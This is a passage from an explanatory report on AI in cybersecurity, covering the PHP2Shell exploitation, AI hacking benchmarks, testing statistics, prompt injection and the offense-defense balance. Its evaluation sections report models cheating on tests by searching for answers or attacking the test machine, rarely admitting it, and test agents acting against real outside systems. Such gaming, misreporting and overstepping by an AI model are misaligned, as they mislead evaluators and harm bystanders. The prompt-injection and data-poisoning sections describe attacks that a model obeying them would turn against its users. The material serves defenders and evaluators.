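The first known attack attempt came on 17 October, four days before the patch and before any of the leaks. One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded it. In *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, Riley (2026) reports that the company does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Someone may have told the attacker about the flaw, or the attacker may have found it independently.

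Attempts multiplied once the patches were public. Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by late that evening. But very few attempts were known to have succeeded at first. Defiant, a company that protects more than 5 million WordPress websites, had confirmed no break-ins by 22 October.

One reason is that an attack had to suit the setup of a particular server. By 26 October, a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had made unusually easy to exploit, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn a claim linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its decoys by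 28 October and two successes, both from one address. These counts don't give a success rate for real websites because the number of successes depends on how many of the decoys were vulnerable.

A serious attack had already happened by then, but nobody had publicly reported it. On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described the attack, which the Israeli security company Dream had observed three days earlier. A suspected China-linked attacker took full control of 25 servers running one manufacturer's firewall software, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) puts the number of firewalls at 24.

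The attacker had narrowed a much longer list to 240 targets, and about one in ten attacks succeeded. The attacker combined an exploit made for that firewall with a Linux vulnerability that had been public since May. Dream thinks AI helped, because the attacker had installed Claude Code and the style of nearly 40 scripts looked AI-generated. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show which parts of the attack AI made possible.

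A patch for PHP does not immediately protect everything that uses PHP. The firewalls, for example, ran version 8.0.30, while the October patches were for versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners could not simply install one of those patches and probably needed an update from the manufacturer.

The problems with PHP continued in November. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that details of a related, unpatched vulnerability had become public two days after the October patches. On 19 November, the developers patched seven critical vulnerabilities, and one of those patches completed an October fix that had not fully worked, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that opened a similar route for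 attackers.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The attacks were smaller than many people had feared. But some of the websites that went offline or hurried to patch might otherwise have been broken into, so the small number of break-ins does not show that the precautions were unnecessary. Site operators also had to decide what to do before anyone knew how hard the flaws would be to exploit.

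### Calculating how long a system is exposed

The danger from a vulnerability depends partly on how long attackers can use it against a particular system:

exposure window = day the owner installs the patch − day an exploit exists

If the result is negative, the window is zero, because the owner installed the patch before anyone could attack. Suppose the hospital installs a patch on day 30. If an exploit exists from day 20, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI helps an attacker write the exploit by day 5, the window grows to 25 days, even though the hospital installs the patch just as quickly.

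AI can also shorten the window by helping developers find the flaw and write the patch sooner. The hospital benefits only if it also installs the patch sooner. If it always installs patches on the first of the month, a patch that arrives a week earlier may make no difference.

Three cases from 2026 show how much the timing varies. In July, attackers began using a serious WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The other two cases are the October PHP flaws and a related flaw that became public two days later.

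| Case | Start of the window | Patch released | Exposure if installed that day | Exposure if installed a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress flaw | 17 July, 90 minutes after the patch | 17 July | Less than a day | About 7 days |
| October PHP flaws | 17 October, first known attempt | 21 October | 4 days | 11 days |
| Related PHP flaw | 23 October, details made public | 19 November | 27 days | 34 days |

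These figures are rough. The attempt on 17 October may not have worked, and the last row assumes that someone could write an exploit as soon as the details were public. The true windows could also be longer, since attackers do not announce when they first have an exploit. Calif had one in August but gave the details to PHP's developers, so the window does not start then.

Amazon argues that organizations should now measure their deadlines for urgent patches in hours. Many allow 7 or 30 days for critical flaws in internet-facing systems. In the WordPress case, nearly all of the exposure came from owners' delay in installing the patch, so they could have avoided it by patching sooner. For the related PHP flaw, however, owners had to wait 27 days for a patch.

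One way to patch within hours is to install updates automatically. WordPress forced automatic updates for the July flaw, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Automatic updating suits an ordinary website better than a hospital system that doctors depend on. A faulty update there could cause harm, so the hospital may want to test a patch first.

A filter that blocks known attacks can protect a system in the meantime. Defiant gave paying customers of its security product, Wordfence, such a filter on the day of the WordPress patch, but users of the free version were due to get it 30 days later, on 16 August. Taking a system offline also protects it, but users lose the service.

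### Why finding more flaws can overload maintainers

The people who look after a piece of software, called its maintainers, have to check each reported flaw before they can fix it. AI has made reports much easier to write, but it has done less to reduce the work of checking them, especially when a report is wrong.

According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 14 October and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. If each published vulnerability came from one report, about 12% of the reports the team finished handling described new, real vulnerabilities. The figures cover reports written with and without AI, so they do not show how often AI is wrong.

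At that pace, the team finishes about eight reports a week. If ten arrived each week, the backlog would grow by about 100 in a year, and around 12 of those would describe real vulnerabilities. The maintainers could not tell which 12 without reviewing the reports. Daubois says the team has a backlog but does not give its size.

Maintainers can also use AI to check reports. PHP's team uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI system, to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause. A person still tries to reproduce each flaw, decides how serious it is, and writes or reviews every patch. According to Daubois, an unchecked AI report of a crash that no one can reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm.

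The hardest part of the October case was choosing a fix, and faster checking would not have solved that. Few people understood that part of PHP well enough, and a bad choice could have broken many websites. The security team has since started changing its processes so that it can decide by majority. This may speed up the next difficult fix more than another AI model would.

More discoveries also mean more work for the people who install patches. Attackers can turn patches into exploits, as the operator of exploit_agent did. If maintainers release ten times as many patches but the hospital's technicians can install no more than before, some of the hospital's systems will stay exposed for longer.

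Searching for flaws less often would not make software safe. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, so an attacker with a similar model might have found it at about the same time. The two reports are imperfect evidence of this, because Calif was using OpenAI's model in a project OpenAI funded.

Researchers can ease the load by agreeing on how to report the flaws they find. After the PHP case, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found with AI, in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security models for defenders with few resources.

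Access to AI models does not fund patch review, and many of PHP's patch reviewers are volunteers. Scherzer, who published the October fixes, had joined the PHP Foundation's security staff only in September. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that a grant paid for Scherzer to help temporarily with the influx of AI-assisted reports, mainly by fixing bugs too minor to count as vulnerabilities.

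## Why AI security tools are hard to test and can be attacked

Evaluating an AI security product is harder than checking an AI's bug report, which a maintainer can do by trying to reproduce the flaw. According to GAO, there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense, so a product's score depends heavily on the testing method.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Leading AI agents scored above 90% at writing patches on one benchmark and below 30% on another, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either score. The two benchmarks used different flaws and different definitions of a successful patch. One checked whether the patch stopped exploits that people had written, and the other used fuzzing.

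### What the main tests measure

The simplest tests of hacking ability are puzzle contests, usually called capture the flag. The AI must find a hidden string of characters by, for example, taking apart a program or breaking weak encryption. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

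Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives Mythos Preview a score of 68.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, about four points different from the other reported score, and gives GPT-5.5 71.4%. The gap between the two models is about three points, which is smaller than the difference between the two reports, so it does not show which model is better at hacking.

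Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but each one tests a single skill, and the AI knows that a solution exists. In a second kind of test, the AI must write a working exploit for a known vulnerability, much as exploit_agent did with newly patched flaws. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used one such benchmark, ExploitBench, to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. This is according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that includes CAISI.

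Testers build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether an AI can combine the steps of an attack, which neither of the other kinds of test shows. AISI's first range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defenses and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security controls and no route deliberately left open by the designers. The models had to find a way in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about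 $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The security company Irregular uses yet another kind of test, FrontierCyber. It gives the AI a goal to reach in real, current software or hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI also tried on Zero Energy. Progress looks very different depending on the test:

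| Test | OpenAI's previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: write an exploit for a known flaw | 78.5% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks: reach a goal in real software or hardware | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| Zero Energy: take over a simulated company network | No successful runs | All 11 completed runs |

ExploitBench was already mostly solved before the newer model scored 100%, and a better model could not score higher. On Zero Energy, results went from no successes to success on every attempt, but this exaggerates the gain in skill because small improvements at each step multiply, as in the earlier eight-stage example. The model that succeeded every time on Zero Energy still failed 70% of the medium tasks on FrontierCyber.

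### Why scores transfer poorly to defended networks

AISI warned in April that its simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying that the networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the tests did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. A model could therefore succeed with an attack that a good security team would have noticed and stopped in minutes. AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

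Zero Energy corrects only part of this. It has stronger controls, but no security team was watching, and Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The lack of defenders in the test matters less for an organization that would not have noticed the attack anyway. Intruders in Mandiant's cases typically had far more time than the fastest run on Zero Energy needed. The result is probably a fair warning to organizations that rarely check their alerts, but a poor guide to what would happen at one with a good security operations center. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

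AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That is the right way to measure ability, but the public version of a model may refuse the same requests. Refusals are also hard to predict. The consulting firm Booz Allen found that one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

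Booz Allen's tests also show how much a score depends on the flaw. Models did almost perfectly when the testers had planted a vulnerability, but all nine scored zero on a genuine, unseen one in a large software library. This seems to conflict with the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic says Mythos Preview found. One likely reason is that Booz Allen gave the models only compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. The zero scores also don't show that models can find only planted flaws, because the harder test had more code to search as well as a new flaw.

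Scores also go out of date quickly. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) is already an updated edition, with results for newer models that replace some of the original rankings. The firm argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk, because an attacker uses it with tools and a framework. Similarly, a hospital that knows a model's benchmark score still knows little about a defensive product built on that model.

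Benchmarks also leave some stages of attack and defense untested. In 2025, Potter and colleagues counted seven benchmarks for exploiting vulnerabilities but none for keeping access and avoiding detection, the abilities an attacker most needs on a defended network. For defense, they found 12 benchmarks for detecting vulnerabilities, four for detecting attacks and none for getting a fix installed.

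### Models that cheat on tests

A model can also score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the rules prohibit or that lies outside the task. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the computer running the test. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time.

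*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These are minimum figures because the AI monitor AISI used to find the attempts may have missed some.

When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so AISI has people read the records of its published tests. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated the results, but it can exclude only the cheating it has caught. AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organization.

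The same behavior could make a defensive tool look good. If the hospital judges an AI agent by how many alerts remain open at the end of the day, the agent could lower that number by investigating the alerts or by changing a setting so that fewer appear. Only someone who checks how the agent reached the result would notice the difference.

### Why the same input can get different answers

Generative AI is also harder to test because it is usually nondeterministic. The variation in its answers has two main causes.

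The first is sampling. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the hospital's AI is assessing the accountant's 3 a.m. login and has reached the last word of its verdict. If "harmless" has a probability of 70% and "malicious" has 30%, the verdict will be "malicious" in about three runs out of ten. An early pick can matter even more, because the model bases the rest of its text on what it has already written. If the analysis begins with the assumption that the accountant is working late, the later sentences are likely to follow that idea.

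A supplier can turn off the random draw and always take the most likely token. This removes most of the variation but not necessarily all of it, because of how computers round numbers. Imagine a computer that keeps only four digits:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000 + 0.4 = 1000

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1000 + 0.8 = 1001

The order of addition changes the result even though the numbers are the same. Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are far smaller, but a language model does billions of such calculations. Suppliers process many customers' requests together to save money, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The hospital's alert may therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

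Such a small difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But an agent uses thousands of tokens per alert, and one near-tie can change the rest of an investigation. Suppliers can fix the order of calculation, but this usually slows the system somewhat.

A deterministic tool's mistakes are easier to reproduce and fix, but the tool is not necessarily accurate. If it misses an attack, it will miss that attack every time. Determinism helps less with predicting how the tool will respond to new alerts, because a small change in wording can still change the answer.

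### How many tests are enough

With a nondeterministic tool, one successful test shows only that success is possible. If the tool fails in a fixed share of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is:

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)^number of runs

A tool that fails 2% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of completing 50 test runs without a failure.

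To rule out a 2% failure rate at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs that a tool this bad would pass them all less than 5% of the time. That takes 149 runs:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 50 runs | Runs without failure needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of runs needed if none fail. If one run fails and no others do, ruling out a 2% rate takes 236 runs in total instead of 149.

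Whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on what the tool does. If the hospital's tool wrongly cleared 2% of the 20 real alerts a day, it would miss one every two or three days. For a tool that can shut down computers on its own, a 2% error rate could be far too high.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of attacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below about 78%. A 78% success rate is plenty for an attacker, who can try again or move on to another network. A defensive product with a similar record might still fail one time in five, so nobody should rely on it. Defenders therefore need much larger tests than those needed to show a threat. At the price of the fastest Zero Energy run, 149 runs would cost about $7,500 in computing, and people would still have to read the records to check for cheating.

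These numbers also apply only if the test cases resemble the tool's real work. Running one alert 149 times shows how often the tool's answer changes for that alert, but not how it handles other alerts. A tool that always misses a rare kind of attack can pass any number of tests that leave that kind out. Testers need many different cases, and several runs of each to see how much the answers vary.

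Attackers make an AI security tool's failures more harmful because they do not choose their methods at random. Someone who finds an input that always fools the tool can use it every time, so an average failure rate of 2% gives little protection. If the failures are random, an attacker can keep trying. A tool that misses 2% of attempts has about a 64% chance of missing at least one of 50 attempts, although repeated attempts also give it more chances to raise an alarm.

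### How an AI tool enlarges the attack surface

Like any other program, an AI security tool may have vulnerabilities, passwords and connections to other systems that an attacker can use. Tools that use generative AI can also be attacked through prompt injection.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to analyze as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the material starts and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the model has no firm barrier between its own instructions and the material.

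Security tools are especially exposed because their job is to read what attackers produce. An outsider can send the hospital an email, or type text into a login form that the server records in its logs. Malware is also text that an attacker wrote. In all three cases, the attacker can get text to the AI without first breaking in.

On 1 September, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported that Russia-aligned attackers had used a malicious script containing a request for help making a nuclear weapon against a target in Ukraine. The request was in a comment, which computers ignore when they run a program, so it did not affect the malware. According to the security company ESET, it was meant to trigger an AI model's safeguards so that the model would refuse to analyze the rest of the code. The script's purpose was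 to install a program that the group uses to deliver more malware.

The trick exploits a safety feature, since a model that refuses more readily is easier to stop. ESET described what the attackers intended, but there is no published evidence that the trick worked. The text could have made the malware easier to catch, because a simple rule can search scripts for sentences about nuclear weapons, which they would not normally contain.

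Other attackers had used a similar method in June, putting fake instructions for biological and nuclear weapons in software packages. The security company Socket said this could disrupt scanners that pass the beginning of a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted data. Such a scanner might refuse to analyze the file, get confused, or reach a verdict before it gets to the malicious part. A better-built scanner would send the file to a person after a refusal. It is dangerous for a scanner to count "no malware reported" as a clean result.

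Prompt injection can do more harm when the AI can act. The think tank FDD (2026) wrote in a public comment that attacks on AI agents can lead to "manipulated actions", beyond the manipulated outputs of a chatbot. For example, prompt injection might cause a triage assistant to label an attack harmless, but it might cause an agent that can change firewall settings to let the attacker in.

### Defenses against prompt injection

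GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), the overview that also contained the 95 percent figure for phishing, lists three defenses identified by NIST. The table adds two that limit the damage to a security tool:

| Defense | How it helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | The model learns to resist malicious requests | Attackers can look for wording that the training did not cover |
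| Filtering users' instructions | The filter stops some attacks before the model reads them | The malicious text may be in a log or email, not in the user's instructions |
| A second AI that looks for attacks | The attacker has to fool two systems | Both read the same text, so one trick may fool both |
| Clearly marking material as untrusted | The model is less likely to take it as an instruction | The model may still follow it |
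| Limiting what the tool can do | A fooled tool has fewer ways to cause harm | The tool can still give a wrong verdict |

GAO notes that no AI system can be fully secured. Limiting what the tool can do is therefore probably the most dependable defense in the table, because it works even when the others fail. For example, an attacker who fooled the read-only assistant that Banstola and colleagues built could have misled an analyst but could not have used the assistant to switch anything off.

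### Poor and manipulated data

GAO's experts also named data quality as a challenge. A tool trained on bad data will make bad decisions, and bad test data can hide the problem.

Potter and colleagues describe three faults in the datasets of network attacks and malware that researchers use to train and test detectors. Some datasets contain duplicates, so the same record may appear in both the training and test data, and a detector can score well by memorizing it. Some contain shortcuts. If every attack in a dataset came from the same computer, for example, a detector could learn to recognize that computer instead of learning to recognize attacks. Some records are also mislabeled. Newer AI models score very highly on these datasets, which may partly reflect the faults.

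Wrong labels do particular damage when attacks are rare. Suppose the imaginary hospital records 1,000,000 events in a day, 20 of them malicious, and someone labeling them mistakes 0.1% of the harmless events for attacks. The data then contains about 1,000 harmless events labeled malicious, along with the 20 real attacks. If a detector were trained on this data, most of its examples of attacks would be harmless events. Even a perfect detector tested on the same data would seem to catch only about 2% of the attacks.

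Attackers can also corrupt the data on purpose, called data poisoning. An attacker already inside a network might increase their activity slowly so that a detector that keeps learning from recent traffic classifies it as normal. Another attacker might add misleading examples to a public dataset that developers use for training. Developers can record where their data came from and keep a trusted set of examples for testing, but that set has to stay small if people check every label. Real logs from many organizations would help, although sharing them raises privacy problems.

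### Why AI agents need their own identities

One of GAO's policy options is to "enhance innovation and research in agentic AI identity management". Identity management is how an organization decides who or what may log in and what each account can do.

The easiest way to give an AI agent access is to let it use an employee's account. Suppose the hospital's triage agent works through a senior analyst's login. It can then do everything the analyst can, including things it never needs to do. If it deletes a file, the deletion is logged under the analyst's name. The hospital also cannot block the agent without blocking the analyst.

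If the agent has its own account, the hospital can give it only the permissions its job requires. For instance, the agent could read login records but not patients' files, and it could propose disabling an account but not disable it. The hospital could also see in the logs which actions were the agent's, and block it immediately if it misbehaved. Credentials that expire after an hour would also be less useful to a thief.

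In most cases where AI models got into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, they used basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials would limit what an agent or an attacker could do with an exposed password.

Existing identity systems do not suit agents very well because they mostly assume a person who joins the organization, keeps one job for years and can confirm a login on a phone. A lead agent might start 20 subagents, use them for ten minutes and shut them down. Each may need different permissions, and someone must be able to trace later which one acted and on whose behalf. The America First Policy Institute says the tools agents commonly use include running code, browsing the web and managing files. These tools also make it hard to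 list every permission in advance.

Verifying an agent's identity cannot protect it from prompt injection. If malicious text causes the triage agent to misuse a permission it has, the login is still genuine and the action looks authorized. Research on identity therefore has to cover more than verifying agents. A system might also check whether an action fits the agent's assigned task, but that is much harder.

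In 2026, the federal government asked for public advice on the security of AI agents. FDD, a think tank, argued in its comment that existing frameworks do not fully address the vulnerabilities agents introduce, because attackers can target the agents as well as the systems they work in. This supports GAO's choice of topic, but the comment does not measure how often agents have misused their access.

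### What better testing environments would need

GAO's option to "expand AI testing environments" most directly addresses the lack of agreed criteria, because testers who use the same environment can at least compare their results. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that AI's cyber abilities are evolving faster than people's ability to measure them, so an environment would also need regular replacement. About eight months after AI first completed one of AISI's test networks, it solved a harder one.

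An environment for testing defensive tools should hide a few attacks among a realistic amount of harmless activity, so that the base rate is right. It should also include prompt injection and corrupted data, and let testers repeat each case many times. Most current environments lack these features. AISI plans to simulate defended networks with endpoint detection and people responding to incidents, which would also show whether a model can attack without being noticed.

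Outsiders also cannot easily repeat AISI's Zero Energy test, which AISI built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open alternative, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and eight simulated networks containing 156 computers. Anyone can check results from an open environment, but its solutions may enter the data that developers use to train models, and later scores would then partly measure memorization. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some examples but keep the final test cases secret.

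Test environments also have to be secure. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design.

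Each of those changes has a drawback. An agent without internet access cannot download tools as a real attacker would, so the test is safer but less realistic. If organizations with less experience than AISI run more testing environments, there could be more accidents of the same kind. Any funding for GAO's option would therefore have to pay for containment and monitoring as well as the simulated networks. A separate option addresses whether buyers should also have to test each product themselves.

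## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

GAO says that AI strengthens both attacks and defenses, but it doesn't say which side gains more. Others have tried to answer that question and reached different conclusions.

Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the idea to Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 to explain when countries go to war. If a new technology helps defenders more than attackers, everyone has less reason to attack. In land warfare, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many people think attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but researchers have debated this for decades without consensus.

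They also measure the balance in different ways, such as by the number of attacks, the damage or the cost to each side. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, puts annual losses from cyberattacks in the trillions of dollars and spending on defense in the hundreds of billions. The high spending could mean that attackers have the advantage, because defense is so expensive, or that defenders have bought enough protection to make the worst attacks difficult. Lohn therefore asks only which way AI will shift the current balance.

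### The case for attackers

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) concludes that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term. It is a "rapid expert consultation", a short publication in which a few specialists advise policymakers without making formal recommendations.

Its main argument is that AI can cut the steps and time in attackers' work more easily than in defenders' work. AI reduces the time, skill and effort attackers need to look for vulnerabilities, write exploits and deceive people. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. AI can write a patch for the imaginary hospital in minutes, but the technicians still have to agree with the doctors on when to restart the server.

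Suppose an attack and the response to it each take 100 hours of work, and AI makes some tasks ten times faster. If AI can speed up 90 hours of the attacker's work but only 30 hours of the defender's, the attack now takes 19 hours and the response takes 73.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave another reason in September, as Martin reported. An attacker's AI usually gets a signal of whether it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its server. Defenders often have no such signal, since a night without incidents may mean only that nobody attacked. They also work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business just as an attack can. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

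Attackers' AI doesn't always use these clear signals well. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported passwords that did not work. But an attacker can discover the error by trying the password, while a hospital that wrongly closes an alert may not learn of its mistake for weeks.

The debate has moved quickly. In September 2025, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged in *Tipping the Scales* that AI had helped defenders on balance but might soon favor attackers. It described AI's ability to carry out complex attacks on its own as "nascent" in the same month that Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

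CNAS also worried about cost. If the best models were expensive to run, defenders might not be able to afford to use them on their whole attack surface, while an attacker could concentrate on one part. Falling costs have since weakened this argument. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated Zero Energy network at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, an organization with a similar network could test itself every week for about $8,700 a year. It would still have to pay people to fix what the AI found, and a test that finds one route into a network does not reveal all the others.

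Easier attacks do not necessarily lead to many more successful ones, which is the best reply to the argument that attackers gain more from AI. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that something other than labor, such as fear of retaliation, may be limiting attackers. AI would not remove that limit. Similarly, a criminal who already has more stolen passwords than they can use gains little from stealing more.

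The evidence so far is consistent with this reply. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers have issued patches at record rates since the summer, but that as of November experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The rise may come later. Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so investigators may not yet know about many of this autumn's intrusions.

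### The case for defenders

Six weeks after Chismon's warning, the NCSC said in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". The two statements are compatible because the review describes an advantage that defenders could have but that "is not a given", while Chismon was describing what defenders can safely automate today.

Defenders' advantage comes from owning the network. They decide which software to install, which computers can connect to one another and what counts as normal behavior. They can also record almost anything that happens and change the network while an attacker is still exploring it.

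Lohn adds that defenders can run large AI models on their own powerful computers. An intruder who wants AI to search a gigabyte of the hospital's private software has to run the model on the hospital's machines or copy the software out, and either could set off an alarm. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers.

Developers can also search their code for flaws before release, when nobody can yet exploit them. In software already in use, AI can at least give defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers do. The British government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week trial of AI on its own networks, then expanded it to live systems. The trial found "hundreds of potential security issues", some critical.

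Defenders would gain most if the flaws started to run out. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately with equally good AI. The defender fixes every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed:

usable flaws = 1,000 × chance of finding a flaw × (1 − chance of finding a flaw)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
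|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |

In this simple model, better AI helps the attacker at first and the defender later, even though both sides always have the same AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Garfinkel and Dafoe with examining, in 2019, what happens in cybersecurity when both sides scale up.

The National Academies also expect the balance to shift toward defenders over time, but for a different reason. They think AI could let defenders look for flaws, patch them and watch for attacks continuously instead of periodically. This would favor defenders because they can see their own systems better than outsiders.

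The model leaves out two serious problems. Defenders do not fix every flaw they find, and fixes take time. Programmers also keep writing new code, increasingly with AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its coding work. If new flaws appear as quickly as defenders remove old ones, the total number will not fall.

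It is hard to tell whether the number of remaining vulnerabilities is shrinking. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026. Those patches are good for Linux users, but the count doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities remain.

Researchers could learn more by comparing independent searches, which would let them estimate how many flaws exist in total. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, a rough estimate of the total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. If the teams find almost entirely different flaws, the total is probably much larger. The estimate tends to be too low when both teams use similar models, because they are likely to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

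Developers can prove mathematically that some programs do what their specifications require. Lohn notes that even a superhuman AI could not directly break software proved secure. It could still attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as that the hardware works correctly.

### Why Lohn found no single answer

Lohn collected from earlier research nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, then considered how better AI would affect each. He also examined 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer about who benefits, and he called his own evaluations preliminary.

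In April 2025, Lohn thought AI was often too unreliable to act fully autonomously or to help unskilled attackers much. The cases from 2026 contradict this, but the paper's arguments have held up better because they mostly concern how attack and defense differ.

The best-known argument is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and blocks a million methods of attack, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if the defender missed just one of those thousand.

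How likely this is depends on what share of all possible methods the defender has blocked. If the attacker's thousand are a random selection, the chance that at least one works is:

chance of an unblocked method = 1 − (share blocked)^1,000

An attack may also need several unblocked methods, for example to get in, take over an administrator's account and copy out data:

| Share of methods blocked | Chance the attacker has at least one that works | Chance the attacker has at least three that work |
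|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
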